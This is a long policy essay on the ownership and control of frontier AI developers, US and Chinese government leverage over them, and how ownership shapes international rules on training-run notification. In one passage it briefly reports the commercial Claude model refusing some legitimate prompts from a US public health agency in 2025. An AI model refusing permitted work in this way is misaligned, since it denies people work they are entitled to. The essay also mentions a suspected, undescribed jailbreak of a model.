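# Ownership of Frontier AI Development and the Options for International Governance

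## Who owns the companies that build frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few organisations, most of them in the United States and China, train such models. Policy writers call these organisations developers, and nearly all are companies.

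Politicians and researchers compare AI to nuclear weapons more often than to any other technology. Governments paid for the first bombs, ran the programmes that built them and still own every warhead. The limits they later negotiated applied to their own weapons. A government that negotiates over frontier AI is mostly negotiating over models and data centres that it does not own. Whether that difference narrows the range of possible international rules, or only changes their form, depends first on who the owners are and what their ownership lets them decide.

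The rules differ in who makes them and who can undo them. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. A statute is a law passed by a legislature and enforced by courts and agencies within its territory. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes, alone or with others, and can later withdraw. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, made one in November 2026, on the day its shares began trading. In a message that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, but a later chief executive could drop that promise.

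### Ownership and control

Ownership here means legal title to a developer, with the returns and votes attached. The question is whether a state, private parties or both hold that title. Financial writers often use the word more narrowly, for the percentage of a company's shares held by pension funds, index funds and other institutions. Despite the name, a "public company" is privately owned unless a state holds the shares. "Public" means that anyone may buy the shares on an exchange.

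Control is the power to decide what a developer trains, releases, withholds or shares. A company's owner often controls it too, but company law lets founders separate the two roles. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of Claude, shows how far the separation can go. A trust elects four of its seven directors through a single share that carries no claim on the company's profits or assets, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon owns about a seventh of the company but elects no directors.

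### A foundation, a trust and the founders' share

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that the company warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose. This legal form protects directors who choose caution but does little to require it. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders, not the affected public, can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Much therefore depends on who picks the directors.

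OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to attract investment, with Microsoft as the largest investor. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board. The Foundation has this right even though its stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's, at 26% compared with 27%, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026).

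Those percentages are probably out of date. Microsoft disclosed its 27% stake at the restructuring, when it was worth $135 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential S-1 Filing* (2026). If neither Microsoft nor the Foundation bought shares in that round, each one's stake would fall to around 23%. The Foundation would keep its authority, since its right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. Its interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167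 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Anthropic divides power in a more complicated way, among five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these classes, which are set out in the company's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Class A is the ordinary kind that anyone can buy, with one vote per share. Class N, for business partners such as Amazon and Google, earns the same returns but has no general vote. Class E gives employees a vote on a few special matters. Class F and Class T consist of one share each, and those two shares carry most of the control.

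The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a joint company. The share carries no right to profits, but it gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also counts between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and similar rights. Together, these are roughly 10% to 13% of the company, depending on how one treats shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing their voting majority.

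Two clauses limit the arrangement. If a majority of the seven founders cannot agree how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders, which would leave the decision to stock market investors. If the joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained.

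The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Four were filled in late October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. As *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out, they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, and under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who objected to the release of a model would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

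It is less clear who could overrule the trustees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written before the share sale, loops (2026) found no clause in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi read the later prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the trust is a check on outside investors and on founders who have lost their employees' support, but a weak one when founders and employees agree. Zvi also thought the trustees looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

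Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 changed who owns the company far more than who controls it. The company priced its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, and trading opened at $111.50 the next day. Together, buyers of Class A shares can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote. After the sale Amazon was to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake would reach 23.8%, still without a vote, if it converted all its notes into shares.

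### The main developers in late 2026

The table adds six other developers. In the last column, "company" means that private parties hold all or nearly all of the shares, and "mixed" means that state bodies hold a substantial part.

| Developer | Who owns it | Who controls it | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, roughly a quarter each; Amazon, SoftBank, Nvidia, staff and others | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Company |
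| Anthropic (US) | Stock-market investors, Amazon, Google, founders, staff; some sovereign funds | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven directors) and the founders (50.1% of general votes) | Company, with minority state investors |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | Alphabet, Google's listed parent company | Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most votes | Company |
| Meta (US) | Stock-market investors and Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Company |
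| xAI (US) | SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Company |
| DeepSeek (China) | Founder Liang Wenfeng and firms tied to his hedge fund, High-Flyer | Liang | Company |
| Alibaba (China) | Stock-market investors in New York and Hong Kong | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers who nominate most directors | Company |
| Zhipu, also Z.ai (China) | Stock-market investors in Hong Kong, founders, venture funds, city investment funds | Its founding group | Mixed |

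Founders hold the deciding votes at several of the American companies. Weinberg and Pau reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to give its co-founders extra votes to help shield them from pressure by outside shareholders. Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta also have shares with extra votes, but their positions are only partly similar. Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of Meta's votes in 2025 with less than a seventh of its shares, and unlike Anthropic, Meta has no outside body that elects a majority of its board. Alibaba's Partnership is closer in form to Anthropic's trust because its power is also to choose directors, though its members are the company's own managers.

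The rows for Chinese companies need more caution. DeepSeek is not listed on a stock exchange, and its row is based on Chinese company records from 2025, so it may omit later investors. Zhipu took money from several cities' investment companies, including those of Hangzhou and Chengdu, before it listed in January 2026. Shareholdings are also a poor guide to state influence in China, because officials can steer companies in which the state owns no shares.

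### How much of the field is in private hands

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey, attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. It used a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, in which a model can qualify as notable by advancing the state of the art, by drawing many citations or by being widely used. Many of the models counted were far from the frontier. The index also classifies developers by type of organisation, so a company with a state shareholder still counts as industry. The company share is, if anything, higher for frontier models alone, since every developer in the table is a company, including the one in mixed ownership.

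Ownership of the hardware has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that companies owned 40% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The largest government machine in the dataset, El Capitan at a US national laboratory, had less than a quarter of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. The 80% figure is rough, because the dataset covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world total and secret government facilities would be the hardest to find, but it would take a great deal of hidden government hardware to put companies in the minority.

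Owning computing power also gives some shareholders influence beyond what their shares provide. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's whether or not it uses them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quoted. OpenAI told its investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". A supplier in that position cannot appoint a director, but it can influence how fast a developer grows. Any government that regulates the supplier therefore gains indirect influence over the developer.

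### States as part-owners

Several sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states, hold shares in American developers. GIC (2026), one of Singapore's funds, announced in May that it had co-led a financing round for Anthropic. Temasek, another Singapore state investor, and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company, also took part. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the Qatar Investment Authority among Anthropic's investors as well. These investments give foreign governments a financial interest in an American company but little say in how it is run, because a fund with ordinary Class A shares holds only part of the 49.9% of votes and cannot outvote the founders.

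In 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada's federal government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer, as part of a larger financing round. The government negotiated the deal through the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company that manages public assets. BetaKit judged it likely to be the largest equity commitment Canada has ever made to a technology company, though Anthropic raised more than fifty times as much from its share sale. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said that the investment "gives us a seat at the table to control and build this technology". Under the conditions that BetaKit reported, the government pays in stages and Cohere reports regularly on jobs and investments in Canada. Neither condition gives the government power over what Cohere trains or releases, so the reported terms do not support Solomon's use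 of the word "control".

In the opinion article *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) treated such stakes as the beginning of nationalisation, a word that more often means the transfer of a whole company to the state. His examples included reported talks about a 5% US government stake in OpenAI and a possible small Indian stake in the developer Sarvam AI. A holding of that size would bring a government dividends and some political credit, but very little power over decisions. Kalash argued that a state that profits from a developer may become less willing to investigate it or impose liability on it. The same motive could make the state reluctant to accept international limits on the developer's growth. He proposed that governments hold any such shares in a public fund with capped or suspended votes, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

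## How much control do governments have over developers they do not own?

A government that owns no part of a developer can still refuse to buy its products, test its models before release, order it to restrict a model, or compel it to supply the state. It can also take shares in the company or seize it. These steps grow more drastic in roughly that order, but a more drastic step does not always give the government more control. A small shareholding, for example, gives it less say over a model's release than an order to restrict that model does. In 2026 US officials and legislators used, threatened or raised all of these steps. Several were directed at Anthropic, whose lawsuits put much of the evidence on the public record.

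### Procurement and the Anthropic dispute

A government that buys AI can, like any customer, set terms and go elsewhere if the seller refuses them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began that way. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Neither side disputed these facts, which come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

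In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in a memorandum requiring all the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". A large buyer can therefore change developers' rules without a new law, because companies that want its contracts must drop their own limits on lawful military use. It has no such leverage over a company willing to lose the work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

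On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were contradictory because they treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

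Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Civilian agencies complied almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a pending request to authorise it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

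Hegseth's order used the Pentagon's power over its contractors to cut Anthropic off from part of the private market, including work unrelated to the military. This went well beyond a customer's decision to buy elsewhere. Anthropic told the court that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence to rebut the estimate.

### Two courts, two answers

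Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws that send challenges to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military supply during an active conflict (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

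In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the law he cited, which concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government weakened its own case when, one day after the formal designation, the under secretary who had described Anthropic as a hostile party emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

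The judgment left the government's ordinary purchasing powers intact. Lin said that the department could choose any AI supplier and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She also rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had no legal authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. But she prohibited retaliation and the attempt to extend an exclusion from military systems into a general boycott.

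On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that heavily restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. However, they said the law before them did not require the supplier to have a bad motive. It covered anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than arrange, operate or control.

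Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted news report. Anthropic similarly argued, when it asked the full court to rehear the case, that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This complaint has some force for AI in particular. Developers commonly train their models to refuse certain requests, so on the majority's reading a department could exclude almost any developer over a refusal it disliked.

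Both rulings were in force in late November 2026. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It could not stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere, and civilian agencies could still buy it. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

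### What the buyer of a model gets

Undisputed evidence in the litigation also showed that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test first. This evidence contradicted the Pentagon's four-page justification for the designation, which claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

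The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version of Claude, though they had no evidence of such a plan. The judges in Washington were concerned that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude that customers cannot remove, but they did not question the company's intentions. Such restrictions interfered with government work on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggested malice or negligence.

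A military can decide how to configure a warhead it owns, but when it buys access to an AI model, it gets behaviour that the developer settled during training. It can test that behaviour but not easily rewrite it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, based his case for the Pentagon on this dependence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. However, he objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders could not then be sure what the product would do. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why contractors should have had to stop using Claude for unrelated work.

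### Access before release

Pre-release testing concerns models meant for everyone, whereas procurement affects what the state can use. In the United States, this testing has mostly depended on developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic took part first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined later. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* noted that the department published a page about the additions and then took it down.

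Trump's executive order of June 2026 formalized this kind of access. The administration had withdrawn an earlier version in late May, while its officials disagreed about how close the government should be to the developers. The order created a voluntary 30-day channel for developers of the most capable models to give federal agencies access before release. The agencies run classified tests and must keep the companies' information confidential. The order rejected a licensing system, so developers do not need permission to release a model, and a bad test result does not by itself prevent the release.

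The order therefore lets the government gather information, but what officials can do with it depends on their other powers. Participation is voluntary, though it can become hard to refuse. The Cairo Review cited reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation around every major launch. Developers have reasons to agree because they want government contracts and official help with chips, electricity and building permits. A company that declined would break no rule, but officials might be less helpful with all of these.

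Anthropic had already shared a model with the government on its own terms before the order existed. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. It withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to organisations it selected for defensive work. The company briefed senior officials first and later extended access to government partners. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which carries out electronic espionage, and NASA began using the model in April, while the government was still defending its order to cut ties with Anthropic.

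### The restriction on Fable 5

The government went further with Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 for general use, and directed a temporary restriction on access in mid-2026. Anthropic said in a statement that officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into doing what it was trained to refuse. The government published no evidence and no details of the method. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

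Amazon apparently played a central part. Public reports suggested that its cloud business had alerted US officials to the suspected weakness. Amazon seems to have had more effect on the model's availability as a supplier with access to officials than it could have had through its non-voting shares. The Cairo Review inferred that cloud companies could become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, because developers depend on a few of them to train and run their models.

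The episode is the clearest American case of a government limiting a model that its developer had judged ready for release. The legal basis for the restriction is much less clear. The Cairo Review described a process improvised by the White House, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and the developer, and concluded that nobody had settled who may delay or restrict a model. Export controls, which the United States already applies to advanced chips, can give a government formal authority over technology that leaves the country. An improvised restriction may be just as effective for a few weeks, but a company has little idea when the next one will come or how to challenge it.

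Foreign customers, such as hospitals and ministries that build their services on an American model, face the same uncertainty and have even less influence over the US government's decisions. The Cairo Review expected such episodes to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and no government can easily withdraw copies that users already have. Restricting one company's model may therefore push some users towards developers over whom American officials have no control.

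### Compulsion, shares and seizure

The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. The government has used it on frontier AI developers mainly to gather information. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order relied on it to make them report safety tests and large computing clusters. The use Hegseth threatened against Anthropic would have gone much further. He never carried out the threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Act can override a developer's terms of use.

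Even a successful order might have achieved less than he wanted. It might have forced Anthropic to hand over the existing model without the two contractual limits. But removing restrictions that came from training would have required Anthropic's engineers to train a different model, and it is harder to compel skilled research than to make a company fill a steel order ahead of others.

Share ownership often gives a government less influence than measures that look weaker. In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading developers, and his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. Under the agreement Intel announced in August 2025, the government received 9.9% of the company but no seat on the board, and it promised to vote with the directors on most matters. The 5% stake in OpenAI under discussion would give it even less influence, since the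 OpenAI Foundation appoints the board.

A government that wants control can ask for special rights instead of a larger stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share", a single share that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A similar share in a developer could let a government veto the release of a model. Anthropic's trust already draws its power over the company from special rights rather than a large stake.

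Seizing a developer would in principle give a government full control over it, but American law gives the president less room to do this alone than to use other forms of control. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even during the Korean War. Congress could grant such authority, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as one possible response to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A takeover would also raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and developers' many contracts with other companies. These obstacles would matter less if political leaders believed that a private company was about to build something that could decide a war.

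### How China steers its developers

The Chinese government has more control over private developers. Developers must register public-facing models with the authorities, and officials can use cybersecurity reviews, data rules and informal instructions to change what a company does. The state also influences which firms get computing power and government contracts. The Cairo Review called this "state steering" and argued that it gives Beijing less reason to seize a developer, since officials can usually get what they want while the company stays private.

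Small shareholdings can add to that influence. Chinese state bodies have taken stakes of around 1% in units of some internet companies, with special rights attached. In 2021 one such stake, in a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, came with the right to appoint a director. Officials also put pressure on developers by trying to influence individuals. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

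Heavy use of this authority could weaken China's best developers, which need skilled engineers, paying customers and some freedom to experiment. A company that answered mainly to officials could lose its researchers to competitors. Chinese policy reflects this concern. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy, and planning documents promise pay reforms and easier movement between companies and research institutes. But the current five-year plan also calls for model evaluation and a national system for monitoring computing power and directing its use. State-owned companies are also investing in computing centres, which private developers may come to depend on.

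According to The Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies openly use American models. Chinese military contracts would probably be secret, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the government with more formal power over its developers has involved them more in defence work.

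### Soft nationalisation or sovereign companies?

Soft nationalisation means growing state control over a developer that stays in private ownership. The idea plausibly assumes that a state worried about cyberattacks, weapons and foreign rivals may need a say over a few dangerous uses of AI but have no wish to run a chatbot business. It can add controls one at a time and avoid the expense and legal trouble of a takeover. On this view, private ownership does not show that a company is free of state control.

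An essay in The Cairo Review argued that soft nationalisation in the United States is "already underway" and described it in stages. The government first learns about developers' work through reporting and tests. It then attaches conditions to training or release, and later draws developers into classified work with guaranteed access for the state. Full nationalisation would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The essay predicted that the process would advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

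The evidence from 2026 supports parts of this account. Officials see more of developers' work before release than they did a few years ago, and intelligence agencies use the developers' most capable models. There is much less evidence of government control over release. The main example is the Fable 5 restriction, which was temporary, and the June order expressly declined to create a licensing system. The US government has less formal power over the launch of a frontier model than over the sale of a new medicine, which needs official approval, and few people would describe the drug industry as softly nationalised. If soft nationalisation includes every duty to report or submit to tests, the term describes ordinary regulation.

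The political scientist Ian Bremmer has made nearly the opposite claim. In a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, where they set and enforce rules that governments cannot easily control. Hegseth made a hostile version of the same point when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026 and kept its two limits, and the dispute did not prevent its record public offering that November. The company also built Mythos and decided who would get it first.

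Anthropic's power in the dispute, though, came largely from the state's own institutions. It resisted the executive branch by going to court, and the protection it won lasts only as long as the courts uphold it. Federal agencies stopped using its products within days of a social media post by the president. Anthropic publicly disagreed when officials directed a restriction on Fable 5, but the restriction took effect. One developer's refusal also matters less when a competitor will accept the terms, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon shows. The Pentagon has not yet faced a refusal by every leading developer at once, which would be a harder test of Bremmer's claim.

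A government can punish a developer it does not own more easily than it can direct one. This matters for international rules because a state that signs an agreement must be able to make its companies comply. Other states may also overestimate its control. Chinese analysts already take the Anthropic dispute as proof that Washington will override private safety limits for national security, according to The Cairo Review, while many American analysts assume that Chinese developers are effectively state-run. Negotiators who believe either view could blame a government for a release it had no legal power to stop.

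## What changes when the regulated party is a state rather than a company?

A government that signs an agreement about private developers needs laws, inspectors and courts to carry it out, whereas one that runs its own AI programme has only itself to restrain. Suppose, for example, that the United States, China and several other states agree to tell one another 90 days before anyone in their territory starts a training run that uses more than a set number of calculations. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) similarly suggests that states could adapt the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres, to give notice of large training runs.

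The rule could apply in a world where a ministry in each country trains all the frontier models, or in one where companies train them, as they do today.

### One rule under two owners

A head of government can apply the rule to a ministry with a single instruction. The leader could defect by never sending it, or the minister by ignoring it. Other states would find out only when a notification they expected did not arrive, and they could hold only the state responsible. To bind companies, a legislature has to pass a statute that defines a training run, sets the threshold and gives an agency power to enforce it. Legislators can weaken the bill or vote it down, perhaps after lobbying by developers. This happens in public, but no court will punish a legislature for it, so other states can again act only against the state as a whole.

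The government then has to know which runs the rule covers. A ministry knows what it is planning, but an agency that supervises companies has to find out, for example by requiring a licence that obliges developers to report their plans. A company might divide one large run into two that each fall below the threshold, or give the work to a foreign subsidiary. Its cloud supplier would be well placed to notice, because it can see how many chips the company uses and for how long. The agency can punish the company by withdrawing its licence. But officials may also grant exemptions to a company they want to help, and other states would have to detect these exemptions.

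If a government ministry starts a training run without giving notice, few people can object. Its engineers would know, but they could go to prison under secrecy laws for saying so. Foreign intelligence agencies might detect a new data centre from its construction and power supply, but probably not what it was computing. Foreign inspectors could enter only with the government's consent. A company that gives no notice has to hide the run from more people, including suppliers, investors, staff who may soon work for a competitor, and domestic inspectors who can demand its records. The hardest company case for other states is one in which the government discovers the breach and helps conceal it, because they then face much the same problem as with a secretive ministry.

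State and private ownership differ most in how violations can be punished. A government that fined its own ministry would only move money from one public account to another. It could dismiss the minister, but this would mean little if the leader had approved the run. Other states could protest, stop giving notice themselves or impose sanctions on the whole country. When the violator is a company, its government can fine it, revoke its licence, stop it from selling its models or prosecute its managers. Foreign governments can also close their markets to the company, a penalty that would not affect a ministry that sells nothing. The rule has more chances to fail under private ownership, but there are also more witnesses to a violation and more people who can be punished for it.

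### Motive, secrecy and mobility

A company has a commercial reason to break a rule requiring 90 days' notice, since the notice could reveal to competitors what it is building. A regulator can deter it by making a breach cost more than it gains, though this works less well on developers whose leaders care about things other than profit, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic. A ministry would most likely break the rule to get ahead of a rival state in cyber operations or weapons, and no fine could outweigh that. It might also follow the rule for security reasons, to keep receiving the rival's notices.

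A state can classify a whole AI project, including its existence. A company can protect its methods as trade secrets, but it can rarely hide a large data centre, and a listed company must tell investors about major spending. However, companies have legal rights against the state that a ministry lacks. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, although the courts allow exceptions for closely regulated industries. A president who wanted to show foreign inspectors a government laboratory could largely arrange it within the executive branch, but would probably need a statute, and perhaps a warrant, to show them a private data centre against the owner's wishes. A company that does classified work for the military can be protected by both classification and these legal rights.

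Companies can also move, at least in part. Nobody can relocate a large data centre quickly, but a developer can rent computing power in another country and train its next model there. The agreement could apply both where a model is trained and where its developer is based, but it would still miss a company that had moved its headquarters and training to states that never signed. A ministry cannot leave its own state, though it could put a facility on an ally's territory.

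The number of parties also matters. If ten companies each had a 95% chance of giving notice properly, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all ten did so would be only about 60%. A single ministry with the same reliability would have a 95% chance, but if it failed, the breach would cover the country's entire frontier programme. If one company failed, the other nine could still be in compliance.

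Some critics of the nuclear comparison think that ownership is not the main problem. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, gave three other reasons why AI is harder to control. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it needs no input as easy to restrict as enriched uranium, and its strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one old warhead changes a country's position. The commentary cited the smuggling of advanced chips into China as evidence that restricting chips would not work as well as restricting uranium. If this is right, governments would struggle to stop models from spreading even if they took over every developer. The argument is weaker against a rule requiring notice of the largest training runs, because only organisations with enormous numbers of chips can attempt them. It would be stronger if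 developers learned to train equally capable models with far less computing power, because dangerous runs would then fall below the rule's threshold.

### When does an act count as the state's?

If someone starts a training run without notice, other states will want to know whether the government has broken its commitment. That depends partly on attribution, the legal test of whether an act counts as the act of a state. The main rules are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. They cover only the responsibility of states, not that of companies. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

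Article 4 attributes to the state whatever its organs do. VKP's *Attribution of acts or omissions to the state*, a law firm's guide, explains that these organs include all the people and bodies that make up the state's organisation and act on its behalf, whether their work is legislative, executive, judicial or something else. A ministry that trains models clearly qualifies. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when its officials exceed their authority, so it could not excuse a secret training run by saying that its engineers disobeyed orders.

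Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A private company that runs a prison is a common example. If a statute empowered one developer to decide whether its rivals' models were safe to release, those decisions could count as acts of the state. The developer's own training runs would not, because it would not be exercising governmental authority when it trained a model.

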